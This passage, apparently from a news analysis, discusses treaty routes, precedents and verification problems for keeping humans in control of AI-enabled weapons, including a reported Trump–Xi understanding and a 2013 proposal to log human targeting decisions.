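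The supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no single state could block it, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, but many other countries destroyed their stocks. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban without the strongest military powers can last for decades, but its members may leave when they feel threatened.

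In 1995, CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them a standard weapon. Armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable soldiers. Drones that find their own targets would be much more useful, so the laser ban is a weak precedent for banning them.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi may have gone further in private. After their meeting on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither side could therefore accuse the other of breaking agreed wording, and the main evidence for the agreement is an American official's recollection.

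Joe Biden and Xi had made a firmer promise in November 2024. They agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Very few people can make that decision, and it should rarely arise. The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover far more decisions, and Bessent didn't define "involved".

The attacks on Iran show how much human involvement in checking targets could vary. One officer checking a thousand targets in 24 hours without sleeping would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Ten officers dividing the same work could have spent about 14 minutes on each target and would have had a much better chance of noticing a school.

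Even with a clear definition, neither government could easily check whether the other was complying. Inspectors under the chemical weapons treaty can measure stockpiles and watch them being destroyed, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that each weapon keep a record of the human decision behind every attack. The state would deposit a short code calculated from the record, and if the record were later changed, it would no longer match the code. After a suspicious attack, inspectors could ask for the original record and check it against the code. This could expose a forged record, but it can't reveal weapons that a state never declared, and a government at war might refuse to release the record.

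Even without inspectors, Trump and Xi could publish their rules on human control, as the United States does with Directive 3000.09 but not with its new targeting doctrine. They could also use the new US-China dialogue to explain how their officers approve attacks. Each side would still have to take the other's word for what happens in a war, when the temptation to act faster is greatest.

China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He told Voice of America that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines beforehand which decisions must stay with people. Trump and Xi haven't said publicly which decisions those are.
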